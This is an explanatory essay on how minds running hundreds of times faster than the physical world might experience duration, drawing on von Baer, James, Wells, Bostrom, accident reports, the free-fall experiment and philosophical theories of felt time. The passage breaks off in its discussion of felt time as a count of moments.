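# Subjective time for minds that run far faster than the physical world

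## What it means for a mind to run faster than the world

Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, as opposed to time measured by a clock. The two differ slightly in people, for whom a minute feels longer when they are bored than when they are busy. They might differ much more in a mind that ran on electronic hardware. Signals travel far faster through electronic circuits than between neurons, so a computer might complete a human-like train of thought in a small fraction of the time a brain would need. Compared with its thinking, people, laboratory experiments and falling objects would change very slowly. Philosophers ask how such a mind would experience duration, and whether it would live through more in an hour than a person does. There are also practical questions about how it should wait for the slower world and plan around it.

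### The speed ratio

The speed ratio of a mind is how many times faster it completes a given train of thought than a human would. The worked examples below use a ratio of 500. In one second, such a mind does thinking that would take a person 500 seconds, or 8 minutes and 20 seconds. If an event lasts *t* on the clock and the ratio is *R*, the mind has *R* × *t* of its own time to think about it.

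| Clock time | The mind's own time at a ratio of 500 |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1 minute | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 20 days 20 hours |
| 8 hours | about five and a half months |
| 1 day | 500 days, or about 16 months |
| 1 week | about nine and a half years |
| 1 year | 500 years |

Dividing the mind's time by 500 gives clock time. An hour of its thinking takes 7.2 seconds, and a year takes about 17.5 hours.

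Here, "the mind's own time" means the time a person would need to think the same thoughts, so it measures how much thinking fits into an interval. At 500 times human speed, an eight-hour experiment leaves room for 4,000 hours of thought. That is five and a half months if the mind never stops, or nearly two years of work for a person who keeps a 40-hour week. Philosophers disagree about whether the wait would also *feel* like five and a half months.

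The ratio also doesn't measure how many trains of thought run side by side. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it about ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would beat one person by only a little. The tenfold speedup depends on the internet keeping up, because a task speeds up by the full ratio only if it consists entirely of thought. Suppose a search takes a person five minutes, including ten seconds of waiting for pages to load. At a ratio of 500, the thinking shrinks to about half a second but the loading still takes ten, so the whole search goes only about 28 times faster.

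Figures in the literature are much higher than 500. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a rough calculation that gives 10,000. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so the hardware would be 10,000 times faster even if one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations. The calculation is explicitly not a prediction of how many operations a spike really takes, and it leaves out everything else that might slow a computed mind down, such as moving data in and out of memory. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) allows that a digital copy of a human brain could conceivably fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. That would take a ratio of around 700,000, since a life of 80 years contains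 about 700,000 hours. At 500, the same life would take 58 days. All these figures assume that a computed mind has one definite speed, which is not obvious when many users share the hardware.

### A ratio between two processes

A speed ratio compares one process with another, so it stays the same if both change by the same factor. Suppose that at midnight every process in the universe, including clocks, chemistry, nerves and falling cups, began to run 500 times faster. A cup would take the same number of clock ticks to reach the floor, and the person who dropped it would have the same number of thoughts as it fell, so nobody could notice the change. Mogensen makes the same point about time itself. If time really passed more slowly or quickly, we would slow down or speed up with it, and so presumably would feel no difference.

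A fast mind experiences the world as slow only when it deals with something that has not sped up. In a simulation that runs at the mind's own pace, a dropped cup still seems to fall in about half a second. The world seems slow when the mind waits for a colleague's answer, a cell culture or a signal from another continent. Some of these things can't get much faster. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a review of the economics and risks of faster computing, Sandberg (2018) finds that computation is still far from its physical limits, while communication and sensing have already reached their speed limits, though they can still gain bandwidth. If he is right, better hardware will tend to widen the gap between fast minds and the things they wait for. He lists this mismatch in pace among the ways people could lose control of fast systems.

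A speed ratio is easily confused with the time dilation of Einstein's special relativity, in which a traveller at very high speed ages less than those who stay at home. The two have different causes, and an ordinary clock tells them apart. Physicists call the time recorded by an ideal clock that travels along with someone that person's proper time. If she flies out and back at a constant speed *v* while a time *t* passes at home, her proper time is

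τ = *t* √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. For 500 seconds to pass at home during one second of hers, she must travel at about 99.9998 per cent of the speed of light. Her watch, her pulse and her thoughts all slow by the same factor, and on board she notices nothing unusual. None of this happens to a mind on fast hardware. A clock bolted to the computer and a watch on the wrist of the technician beside it both advance by one second, and within that second the mind has simply done more.

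### Clock time, judged duration and felt duration

Clock time, also called wall-clock or objective time, is the time measured by an ordinary clock beside the mind. Mogensen argues that it has a definite meaning even though, under relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about the time between two events. A pain's length can be defined as its proper time, the time that an ideal clock moving with the sufferer would measure, and all observers agree on what that clock reads.

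Judged duration is how long someone believes or estimates that something lasted. Felt duration is how long the experience feels, apart from any such estimate. Mogensen distinguishes the two with the case of a woman who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and ever afterwards that the pain lasts no more than five. He argues that she has still had six minutes of pain and that, all else being equal, her mistake has made her no better off. A belief about length can be wrong while the character of the experience stays the same, so if felt duration is real, it has to lie in that character. He adds that felt duration is a philosopher's term for something elusive, and he does not claim that everyone has a clear grasp of it.

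Suppose a mind that runs 500 times faster than the world waits out an eight-hour experiment. The clock time is eight hours. The judged duration depends on how the mind makes its estimate. Checking a clock gives eight hours, while tallying everything it has thought since the start might give five and a half months. Neither estimate settles the felt duration. The mind could know that eight hours had passed and still find that the wait had felt enormous, or it could calculate five and a half months without any particular feeling of having waited that long.

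### What psychologists measure

Research on how people experience time relies on three kinds of measurement. In prospective timing, people know in advance that they will have to say how long a sound or an image lasts, so they can attend to its length as it goes on. In retrospective timing, they are asked only afterwards and have to reconstruct the length from memory. In passage-of-time judgments, people say how fast or slowly time seemed to go. Mogensen notes that most research concerns prospective timing, and that prospective and retrospective timing draw on different mental mechanisms. Both yield judged durations, whereas passage-of-time judgments aim at felt duration.

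The evidence he reviews suggests that the two do differ. For tones of up to half a minute, people's reports that time was going quickly or slowly bore no relation to their estimates of how long the tones lasted, or to the length of the sounds they produced to match them. Over longer stretches a relation did appear. But passage-of-time judgments are an imperfect measure of feeling. The psychologist John Wearden and his colleagues argued in 2014 that when people report that time flew, they have often only looked at a clock at the end and found it later than they thought. They then infer that time went fast, without having felt it during the event. A fast mind with constant access to a clock could make the same error, calling the world slow because it had calculated its own speed relative to the clock, without feeling that time was slow.

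Psychologists commonly explain prospective timing by assuming an internal clock that counts pulses. A pacemaker in the nervous system gives off pulses at a fairly steady rate. When a person starts to attend to an interval, a switch closes and the pulses collect in a store until the interval ends and the switch opens. The person compares the total with totals remembered from intervals of known length and picks the closest match. If the pacemaker speeds up, more pulses collect in the same interval and the person overestimates it. If attention wanders, some pulses go uncounted and the person underestimates it.

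In this model, a fast mind's estimate of a duration depends on its past. If the pacemaker gives ten pulses a second at human speed (an illustrative number), running the whole mind 500 times faster produces 5,000 pulses in each second of clock time. A mind that learned what a second was while running at human speed remembers a second as ten pulses, so it will judge one clock second to have lasted 500. A mind that has always run fast and learned its seconds from a wall clock remembers a second as 5,000 pulses, so it will judge correctly. The pulses are the same in both cases, and every thought during the interval may be too, yet the estimates differ by a factor of 500. Such an estimate therefore reflects how the mind's memory was calibrated and is poor evidence of how long the interval felt.

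### Where the idea comes from

The naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer set out this thought experiment at length in a lecture printed in 1864. He started from the claim that people must measure nature against themselves. He thought our smallest natural unit of time is the time we need to become conscious of a sense impression. He put this at between a sixth and a tenth of a second, which gives us six to ten moments of life per second. A rabbit's pulse beats about twice as fast as ours and an ox's about half as fast, so he inferred that rabbits live through much more than oxen in the same physical time. His proposal later led to a theory that felt duration is a count of moments.

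Von Baer then imagined human life running faster while the rest of nature stayed the same. He cut a life of 80 years, or 29,200 days, to a thousandth of its length and sped up the pulse and the senses to match. Such a person grows old in 29 days and can follow a bullet in flight with his eyes. He watches the moon wax and then wane to nothing, and concludes that it has gone for good. He knows of snow and bare trees only from his ancestors' records, and doubts them much as von Baer's own audience might have doubted reports of an ice age.

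Von Baer then shortens life by another factor of a thousand, to about 40 minutes. Grass and flowers would look unchangeable to these people, and they could tell that an animal was moving only by noticing after a while that it had changed position, as we do with the stars. A philosopher born at six on a summer evening would see the sun sink all his life and predict the end of the world. Von Baer also imagines life and perception a thousand times slower than ours, so that a year would seem to last eight and three-quarter hours and people would see plants grow.

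William James repeated part of this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He supposed that we could note 10,000 events in a second instead of barely ten, and that a life still held the same number of impressions. We would then live less than a month and know nothing of the seasons from our own experience. James thought it rash to deny that such differences exist somewhere among the animals. In the same chapter he wrote, "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." Having 500 times as many thoughts in a second is not the same as being aware of a long second, so anyone who infers the awareness from the number of thoughts has to justify the inference. James and von Baer also tied speed to a short life, but a mind on hardware could run 500 times faster than ours for years. It would see every season, each about 125 years long by its own reckoning.

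H. G. Wells treated the idea as comedy in his 1901 story *The New Accelerator*. A professor invents a drug that speeds up the whole body, and he and the narrator walk among people caught in mid-gesture on the seafront at Folkestone. A dropped glass hangs in the air, and a bee flies past as slowly as a snail. The narrator reckons that they lived half an hour in about a second, a ratio of roughly 1,800, though his heart rate of a thousand beats a second implies a ratio nearer 900. Because the drug speeds up muscles as well as thought, they run at two or three miles a second, and friction with the air scorches their trousers. Later the narrator takes a dose at his desk and writes the whole story in about six minutes. This is closer to the case of a computed mind, whose thought speeds up while the physical world does not.

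The modern version of the idea comes from the philosopher Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made "speed superintelligence" a standard term. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *speed superintelligence* defines it as any system that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. In a passage reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he describes an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the porcelain fall "over the course of several hours" and order a replacement in the meantime.

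The figures for the book and the thesis are about right, but the one for the teacup is too high. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is an hour and a quarter of subjective time at a ratio of 10,000. For the fall to last three hours, the cup would have to drop nearly six metres. At a ratio of 500, the one-metre fall takes 3 minutes and 46 seconds of subjective time.

### Whether the world would look frozen

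Before they drink, Wells's professor tells his friend, "You'll feel just as you do now." That prediction has held up better than the story's frozen street. Mogensen argues that to any mind that perceives the world in its normal way, time will seem to pass neither fast nor slowly, if it seems to pass at any rate at all. He applies this equally to people, hummingbirds and emulations on fast hardware. Judgments about how fast time is passing reflect departures from what is usual for the person making them. A mind that has always run at 500 times human speed would therefore find it normal for a cup to take about four subjective minutes to fall.

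The sentence "the world looks frozen to a fast mind" can mean several things, some better supported than others. It is correct as a statement about rates, because the mind completes a great deal of thought while the cup covers a short distance. It can also describe what the mind is able to see. Von Baer's 40-minute people cannot see animals move, even slowly, and have to infer the movement. Nobody calls the hour hand of a clock frozen in the sense that Wells's cyclist is frozen, although we cannot see either of them move. This reading depends on senses that keep pace with thought, as they do in von Baer and Wells, and a computed mind might not have them.

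The strangeness that makes the stories vivid depends on contrast. Wells's narrator finds the street uncanny because he was walking in it at ordinary speed a few minutes earlier. An emulation copied from an adult human would remember ordinary conversations and objects that fell in an instant, so it might well find its first hours at 500 times human speed very odd. It is hard to say how long the oddness would last. A mind that had never run at human speed would have no such memories, and it might simply know that people are slow, as we know that trees grow slowly.

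If each kind of mind finds its own pace normal, it is unclear what it could mean for one to have more felt time in a day than another. Mogensen proposes starting with variation within a single person. Certain psychological variables change when time seems to a person to pass unusually slowly or quickly. Once researchers identify those variables, they can ask whether the normal values differ between people, birds and digital minds. A difference would count as a difference in how each normally experiences duration. He warns against assuming that there is only one such variable. Several distinct changes in the mind might each lead people to report that time slowed down, and those changes might differ in whether they matter to how well a life goes.

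## What people's experiences of slowed time show

The closest people come to having a mind that runs 500 times faster than normal is a few seconds of danger in which time seems to slow down. Philosophers who write about fast minds draw on survivors' accounts of such moments. Psychologists have tried to produce the effect by dropping volunteers from a tower and by inserting an odd picture into a series of identical ones. Biologists have measured how fast a light must flicker before an animal sees it as steady, which may indicate how finely the animal divides up time.

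### What survivors report

The Swiss geologist Albert Heim fell from a precipice while climbing. Taylor, in *When Seconds Turn Into Minutes*, quotes his claim that the thoughts of those five to ten seconds would take "ten times as many minutes" to tell. Taken literally, that is a ratio of 600, but it compares thinking with telling, and a person can take in at a glance a scene that needs minutes to describe. Heim published other climbers' accounts of their falls in 1892. *Time slows down during accidents*, by the philosopher Arstila (2012), reports that nearly 95 per cent of these climbers described a similar experience of calm, clear thought at up to a hundred times its usual speed or intensity, while time greatly expanded.

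In the 1970s, Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti studied such experiences more systematically in people who had survived life-threatening danger. Arstila gives the main figures from their two papers.

| | 1976 paper | 1977 paper |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 85 | 101 |
| Reported that time slowed | 75% | 72% |
| Reported faster thought | 68% | 61% |
| Reported slowed time, among those who had expected to die | 80% of 59 | 78% of 59 |
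| Reported slowed time, among the rest | 65% of 26 | 63% of 42 |

Slowed time was more common among people who had believed they were about to die. So was faster thought, at least in the 1977 paper, where 68 per cent of that group reported it, according to the philosopher Phillips (2013) in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*. Exactly 59 people in each paper had expected to die, so the two samples may well overlap, and the second set of figures may not independently confirm the first.

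Surprise seems to matter as well as danger. Noyes and Kletti noted that hospital patients with life-threatening illnesses did not report faster thought. In accounts of accidents, slowed time and fast thought usually appeared together. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. The student recalled going through old driving lessons in that time for anything that might help.

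These accounts do not measure how fast people were thinking. If a few seconds feel like five minutes, time has stretched about a hundredfold, which Arstila finds hard to believe literally. He takes it as a sign that the experience had changed so much that people could no longer estimate its length. In one of Noyes and Kletti's cases, a jet pilot whose nose wheel collapsed at launch recalled over a dozen actions needed to recover, all within about three seconds. That is roughly four a second, which is quick but surely not a hundred times quicker than usual. At 500 times normal speed, the pilot would have had 25 minutes of thought in those three seconds, or about two minutes for each action.

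The accounts also come from memory, after an event that badly frightened the person, and only from survivors. If quick thinking helps people survive, it will be more common among survivors than among everyone who has an accident. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You're in Danger* describes a poll, unpublished at the time, that covered 280 experiences of slowed time. About 87 per cent of participants thought the slowing was real and happened in the moment, and fewer than 3 per cent thought it was an illusion. However, they would probably be just as sure if their memory had stretched the event afterwards.

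### The free-fall experiment

Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested for the effect while it was happening. They reasoned that if time slows for a frightened person as it does in a slow-motion film, the person should be able to see things that normally go by too fast. To test this, they needed a frightening event and a display that only unusually fast vision could read.

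The event was a ride at an amusement park in Dallas. A winch lifted each participant, in a harness, to the top of a tower. The participant then fell backwards in free fall for 31 metres and landed in a net after 2.49 seconds.

The participant wore the display like a wristwatch. It showed two digits made of small lights, and each digit alternated with its negative, in which the lit and unlit points were swapped. The visual system usually merges images that arrive within about 80 milliseconds of each other. People read the digits easily when the alternation is slow, but when it is fast, each digit and its negative blend into an even glow. The change from readable to unreadable is sharp, taking place over about 3 milliseconds.

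The experimenters first found each person's limit on the ground. They began with a slow alternation, and after every correct answer they changed the digits and shortened the period by 6 milliseconds, until the person failed three times in a row. The average limit was 47.4 milliseconds for 13 people tested by day and 33.4 milliseconds for 7 tested by night. For the fall, they set the period 6 milliseconds shorter than the person's limit. At these averages, someone whose vision sped up by about 15 per cent in daylight, or 22 per cent at night, should have been able to read the digits. An experimenter on the platform watched for closed eyes, and the team excluded one woman who kept hers shut throughout the fall.

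If vision had sped up by 36 per cent during the fall, participants should have scored about 79 per cent on the digits. They scored far below that, and no better than people who did the same test without falling. Both groups beat the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Stetson and colleagues put this down to practice, or to the wrist moving on landing, which can separate the two images slightly. They jerked the wrists of the people on the ground to make the comparison fair.

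The 36 per cent figure came from seven of the participants, who also estimated how long the fall lasted. After watching someone else jump, but before jumping themselves, they imagined making the fall and timed it with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 seconds. After jumping, they timed the fall again from memory and averaged 2.96 seconds, 36 per cent longer.

That percentage compares the two estimates with each other. Against the real length of the fall, the first was 13 per cent too short and the second 19 per cent too long. A speed-up of only 19 per cent would have made the average daytime display just readable and left the average night-time display just too fast to read. The experiment was therefore well suited to detecting a large change in the speed of vision but might well have missed a small one. If vision had sped up by anything close to the hundredfold described in the accident reports,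 the digits would have been easy to read.

### From the wrist display to a conclusion about time

Stetson and colleagues concluded that time slows in recollection and not in perception. Their reasoning runs as follows.

1. If time as a whole slows for a frightened person, that person sees events in finer detail, just as slow-motion film reveals more of a hummingbird's wingbeats.
2. Anyone who saw in finer detail would read the wrist display better than people on the ground did.
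3. The people who fell did not read it better.
4. So time as a whole did not slow for them.
5. They nevertheless judged that their own fall had lasted longer.
6. So judged duration can stretch while the speed of vision stays the same, and the stretching probably happens in memory.

The flicker test assumes that the brain, not the eye, limits what people can read. If the eye set the limit, a faster brain would make no difference. Stetson and colleagues point out that cells in a cat's retina can follow flicker of around 95 to 120 cycles a second, and that many medicines change people's flicker threshold. Both facts suggest that the brain sets the limit.

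The most disputed assumption is that slower felt time must bring finer perception. *Subjective Duration* (Lee, 2013) illustrates its appeal by opening with how slow-motion replays and time-lapse films reveal patterns in time that would otherwise be invisible. But Phillips sees no need to accept that our perception of duration depends on the resolution of our senses. Arstila argues that vision has several speed limits, around 50 milliseconds for early mechanisms, including those that detect flicker, and around 200 for later processes such as word recognition. A change in the later processes could alter how time feels without affecting flicker vision.

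He also argues that if a person received more images per second but thought no faster, the world would seem to speed up, because they would struggle to keep up, as viewers do with the rapid cuts of an action film. A slowed film also gives the viewer longer to examine each frame. He thinks a frightened person gains the same advantage, receiving no more images than usual but having more time to think about each.

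The disputed assumption that slowed time must bring more detailed perception fails as a general rule, because a computed mind would be a counterexample. Engineers could make such a mind think 500 times faster without changing its camera. It would perceive no extra detail, but it would have hours of its own time to watch a minute pass. The free-fall experiment is therefore evidence only against a speed-up of the whole mind, including vision.

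Arstila also doubts that time slowed for these participants at all. The fall was not sudden. They had put on a harness, ridden to the top and waited for the release, and the seven who estimated its length had already watched someone else fall. He objects that the paper does not report asking them whether time slowed down. It does report their saying that the fall had "seemed to take a very long time", but that describes how long the fall seemed, not whether anything looked slow. The difference between the two estimates may have a more ordinary explanation. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take before they do it, and imagined events seem shorter when people picture them from further away. When these participants made the first estimate, they had watched from the ground and had not yet fallen.

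The experiment didn't test the claim about memory, which Stetson and colleagues offer as speculation. They suggest that the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotional memory, may lay down a richer record of a frightening event, which the person later takes for a record of a longer one. Arstila replies that if memory only stretched the event, the same thoughts would be spread over a longer remembered interval, and survivors should recall thinking slowly. Instead, they recall thinking quickly. Perhaps memory also invents extra thoughts, but it isn't clear why it would, and some of the thoughts seem to have guided actions that saved the person's life.

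An older experiment is also hard to explain by memory alone. Phillips reports that in 1961 Jonas Langer and his colleagues moved people towards or away from a precipice and asked them to judge when five seconds had passed. People moving towards the edge thought the time was up after 3.37 seconds, and people moving away from it after 4.22. They made the judgment during the ride, so a richer later memory of the whole ride could not have produced the difference. The effect was small, about 20 per cent.

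Fear also doesn't always make time seem longer. *The mind's clock in sport*, a review of research on time perception in athletes, describes a study of novice skydivers in which the more fearful ones judged the jump longer and the more excited ones judged it shorter. (The review also covers the free-fall experiment, but wrongly gives the fall as about two minutes long.) The experiments in *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* had the results its title states. That paper attributes the apparent slowing of time in accidents to attention. A driver who watches an oncoming car closely, to judge when to swerve, also attends to its timing, and may overestimate how long it took to arrive. This would not require anything in the driver's mind to run faster.

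Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, separates four things that extreme stress might change:

- how densely the senses record the world
- how much of that record the brain samples
- how fast the brain processes the sample
- how densely memory stores the result.

The wrist display tested the senses directly, and perhaps the sampling. It could not detect faster processing, the explanation Arstila and Phillips prefer and the basis of their theory that felt time depends on the speed of thought. Arstila suggests that the faster processing begins in the locus coeruleus, a small structure in the brainstem. In a sudden threat, it releases noradrenaline across the brain, which can speed up shifts of attention and decisions. This proposal fits the accident reports, but the free-fall experiment did not measure how fast the participants were thinking.

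### The oddball effect

Time can also seem to stretch in a quiet laboratory. In a 2004 experiment by Peter Tse and his colleagues, which Phillips describes, people watched a series of identical black circles with a red one somewhere among them. Each black circle lasted 1,050 milliseconds. The experimenters varied the red circle's duration and found that at 800 milliseconds, people called it longer than the black ones half the time and shorter the other half. Psychologists call this the oddball effect. An unexpected item seems to last as long as ordinary items that are actually 20 to 50 per cent longer.

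In his doctoral thesis, which Phillips quotes, Lee saw a difficulty with the obvious interpretation, that the experience of the red circle expands. If an experience lasted longer than the thing experienced, every later experience would have to start late, and after enough red circles a viewer's experience could lag behind the screen by any amount. Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman proposed in 2007 that the experience of the black circles shrinks instead. The brain responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, so the repeats seem shorter, and the red circle may seem about as long as it is. If so, the effect involves no slowing.

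Pariyadath and Eagleman also tested whether the stretching was general. If a single inner clock paces all experience and speeds up when something unexpected appears, everything else in that moment should seem slowed too. A flickering light should seem to flicker more slowly, and a sound should drop in pitch, as it does on a slowed recording. Stetson and colleagues cite the finding that neither happens. Pitch is a weaker test than flicker because the ear sorts high sounds from low ones partly by where they vibrate the inner ear, before any clock in the brain could affect them.

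The result therefore counts against a clock that paces all of experience. It is compatible with a clock that people use only to judge duration, and there is a good deal of evidence for such a clock. In the 1930s the physiologist Hudson Hoagland tested his wife while she had a fever and found that events seemed to her to take longer than usual. Later experiments have found that stimulants such as cocaine and caffeine, and rapid trains of clicks or flashes, also make people overestimate intervals. All of these effects would follow if the clock's pacemaker ran faster under these conditions.

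### Flicker in animals

A light that flickers fast enough looks steady. The rate at which this happens, called the critical flicker-fusion frequency, differs greatly between species. Mogensen gives about 60 flashes a second for people, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. The bird can therefore see gaps about two and a half times shorter than we can, and the insects roughly three to six times shorter. Some animals also act at these speeds. An assassin fly can process an image and prepare an action in 6 to 9 milliseconds, while a human photoreceptor needs 30 to 60 just to begin signalling the brain.

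Schukraft, in a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of helping animals, argues that many such animals probably live through more experience in a second. Nobody can observe an animal's experience directly, so he infers it as the best explanation of the evidence, as people do when they conclude that an animal is in pain. He thinks an animal with faster nerves, quicker reactions and senses that resolve shorter intervals probably has more subjective moments in each second. He identifies 13 relevant measures, and for songbirds and honeybees the evidence points to between two and ten times as many moments per second as in people. He puts the chance that species differ in a way that matters morally at about 70 per cent.

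Schukraft distinguishes differences in the rate of experience from illusions. Time drags on a dull day, but people don't appear to move in slow motion and a favourite song keeps its tempo, so he sees no reason to think the number of moments has changed. He also notes that human vision, unlike a video camera, has no single frame rate but several limits that belong to different mechanisms. Flicker fusion is only one of these limits, and he treats it as a possible proxy for the rate of experience, not as a direct count of moments.

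Temporal resolution is a flawed proxy for the rate of experience. A high-speed camera can resolve flicker that no animal can see, but it presumably has no experience at all, so fine temporal resolution can't be enough to produce subjective moments. In the free-fall experiment, people tested at night could read a display alternating about 40 per cent faster than people tested by day could, probably because the lights stood out better in the dark. It would be odd to conclude that the night group had 40 per cent more experience in every second.

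Flicker fusion and the accident reports also provide different kinds of evidence. Survivors say that time slowed, but the free-fall experiment gave no sign that fear sharpens vision. The flycatcher has sharper vision, but it can't tell anyone how time seems to it. Mogensen concludes that the two probably need different explanations, so neither can simply replace the other as evidence about fast minds. The animal evidence also covers a much smaller range of speeds. Schukraft thinks the typical rates of all animals span at most a factor of a hundred, with people somewhere near the middle, which would put the fastest animals at about ten times the human rate. A mind at a ratio of 500 would be fifty times faster than that.

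### A mismatch with one's own normal speed

Arstila points out that faster thinking does not by itself feel fast, which matters for fast minds whether or not his account of accidents is right. He compares this to a runner on a new route who sees that her heart rate is very high. She may be running unusually fast, or she may be less fit than she thought, and she can't tell which without knowing how far she has gone. Similarly, people need some sense of how quickly things normally happen before they can notice a change. They are usually unaware of this sense until something doesn't fit it.

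He illustrates this with one of the neurologist William Goody's patients, who moved very slowly because of Parkinson's disease. The man said that his movements seemed normal to him until he looked at a clock, and that the clock on the ward wall seemed to be going exceptionally fast. Of all these cases, his is the closest to life at another speed, because his own pace seemed normal to him, though his thoughts had not necessarily slowed along with his movements.

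People can quickly adapt to new timing. In an earlier experiment by Stetson and other colleagues, participants pressed a key that triggered a flash after a short, fixed delay. After a while, the flash seemed to come at the moment of the press. When the experimenters removed the delay, participants reported that the flash came before they pressed the key. Arstila concludes that people feel a change in their own speed only if it comes faster than they can adapt to it. He uses this to explain why coffee, which acts gradually, doesn't make the world appear slow, and why the long preparation for the free fall may have weakened the fall's effect.

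If that is right, survivors are describing a brief mismatch between how fast they were thinking and how fast they were used to thinking, with only moments to adjust. None of them has described living at a different speed, so their reports do not count against Mogensen's view that a mind which had always run fast would find its own pace normal. The reports are better evidence about a sudden change, such as an emulation jumping from human speed to 500 times that speed. An emulation that sped up by 1 per cent a day would reach the same ratio in about 21 months and might never feel anything unusual, although, like Goody's patient, it could discover the change by looking at a clock.

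## Felt time as the speed of thought, or as a count of moments

Arstila explains slowed time in accidents as a mismatch between how fast people are thinking and how fast they usually think. This is one version of a broader theory that an event feels long when a lot of thought goes on during it. On a rival theory, experience comes in discrete moments, and an event feels long when it contains many of them. Other writers identify felt duration with the amount of information the mind processes. In people, faster thought, finer perception and more information might well go together, which makes the theories hard to tell apart. In a computed mind they could vary separately, because engineers could speed up its thinking without changing its senses, or do the reverse.

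### Duration measured against thought

Phillips starts from a puzzle about a climber who falls for one second and says that the fall seemed to last much longer, perhaps ten seconds. He wants to keep the ordinary beliefs that we perceive how long events last and that our experience of an event lasts as long as the event seems to. If the climber perceived a ten-second fall, these beliefs imply that her experience lasted ten seconds and so continued for nine seconds after she landed. But she could presumably have had the experience she describes even if the impact had knocked her unconscious.

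Phillips's solution is that we perceive only how long one thing lasts compared with another, never a number of seconds. Survivors report that everything around them slowed down, and comparing one slowed event with another would not reveal the slowing. But Phillips points out that the climber is also aware of her thoughts, mental images and memories as they unfold, so she can compare the fall with them. If ten times as many thoughts as usual pass through her mind during the one-second fall, she experiences the fall as lasting as long as all those thoughts. Her experience also lasts one second, and she perceives nothing wrongly. Her only mistake is to judge later that the fall took ten seconds.

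This account also explains why people in accident reports say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. If they perceived the world as slow in absolute terms, they should take their own thinking to be normal. If they perceived their thinking as fast in absolute terms, they would have no reason to add that the world was slow. Phillips thinks they perceive only how fast their thinking is relative to the world, and judge this against their memory of how much thinking and how much outside change normally happen in a second. When they rely on the usual amount of thinking, they conclude that the world has slowed, and when they rely on the usual amount of outside change, they conclude that their mind has sped up. They do both by habit, because the two standards agree in ordinary life.

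An emulation that jumped from human speed to 500 times that speed would face the same conflict on a larger scale. If it judged time by how fast it remembered thinking, a one-second tone would seem to last over eight minutes. If it relied instead on how long it remembered outside events taking, the tone would seem to last a second, but its own thinking would seem 500 times too fast.

Phillips extends the theory beyond emergencies. Fever, stimulants and trains of clicks all make people overestimate durations. Psychologists usually explain this by a faster internal clock, but Phillips suggests that thought may speed up instead. In a 2011 experiment by Luke Jones and colleagues, people did arithmetic faster with repetitive clicks but not with white noise, which also doesn't affect time estimates. This fits the theory, but test performance is an imperfect guide to the speed of thought because,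 as Phillips says, a very anxious or manic person may think faster and do worse.

He also thinks his theory better explains why the effect might have evolved. Thinking faster gives a person in danger more chance to work out where to run, and the apparent slowing of time is a side effect. Some psychologists say that seeing time slowed itself helps people survive, but a charging sabre-toothed tiger arrives just as soon however slow it looks.

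### How a mind could notice its own speed

Phillips and Arstila agree that faster thought makes the world seem slow, but they disagree about how people become aware of the faster thought. Phillips seems to think they are directly aware of their thoughts passing. On Mogensen's reading, Arstila thinks they notice it indirectly, by finding in their dealings with the world that they can shift attention more often, start new actions sooner and react more quickly. *Changes in the representation of space and time while listening to music* explains Arstila's idea by noting that people know roughly how long it takes to read a word, speak a sentence or walk 100 metres, and notice when these things take less time.

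Arstila treats accidents as a special case and explains ordinary estimates of duration by the internal clock, while Phillips offers a single explanation for both.

The disagreement about awareness matters when a fast mind has to wait. Suppose a mind at a ratio of 500 is waiting for an experiment to finish, with nothing new to see and no action to take. On Phillips's theory, the wait feels long if the mind keeps thinking, since thought alone supplies the comparison. He argues that time could never seem to stand still for a conscious mind, because a mind whose thoughts did not change at all would probably not be conscious. On Arstila's theory, the waiting mind has much less evidence of its speed, unless it can notice how quickly its attention moves from one thought to the next.

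The philosopher Simon Prosser proposed a variant in 2016 that depends only on action. As Mogensen describes it, Prosser starts from the enactivist theory of perception, which holds that perceiving something includes perceiving what one could do about it. A goalkeeper, for example, might see a ball as within reach. On Prosser's view, how fast time seems to pass depends on which actions seem possible to the perceiver in a given interval. If a driver could do more than usual in the second before a collision, that second would seem longer. Mogensen regards this as similar to the views of Arstila and Phillips. In people it may be, since someone who thinks faster can usually act sooner, but a fast computer attached to an ordinary robot arm would still have to wait for the arm.

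Theories based on the speed of thought leave out differences in the senses. Phillips and Arstila don't expect perception to become sharper when time seems slow, which fits the free-fall experiment by Stetson and colleagues. But Mogensen argues that this makes their theory poorly suited to explaining how time might feel to a flycatcher, because the evidence about the bird is that it sees faster flicker than we do. To explain differences between species, he turns to the idea that felt time is a count of moments.

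### Felt time as a count of moments

Von Baer's stories about very fast people rested on the hypothesis that consciousness is a succession of moments and that we measure nature by how quickly those moments follow one another. According to Mogensen, the clearest modern defence of this idea comes from the philosopher Merino-Rajme (2014). She divides conscious experience into quanta, or experiential frames. Each quantum presents a specious present, the brief, unified span that we seem to experience all at once as "now". She holds that whatever a quantum presents feels one subjective unit long, and that the felt duration of a longer event depends on how many quanta make up our experience of it.

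Suppose a person has ten frames a second. A three-second tone then has a felt duration of 30 frames. A mind that ran 500 times faster, with its frames sped up to match, would have 15,000 frames during the same tone.

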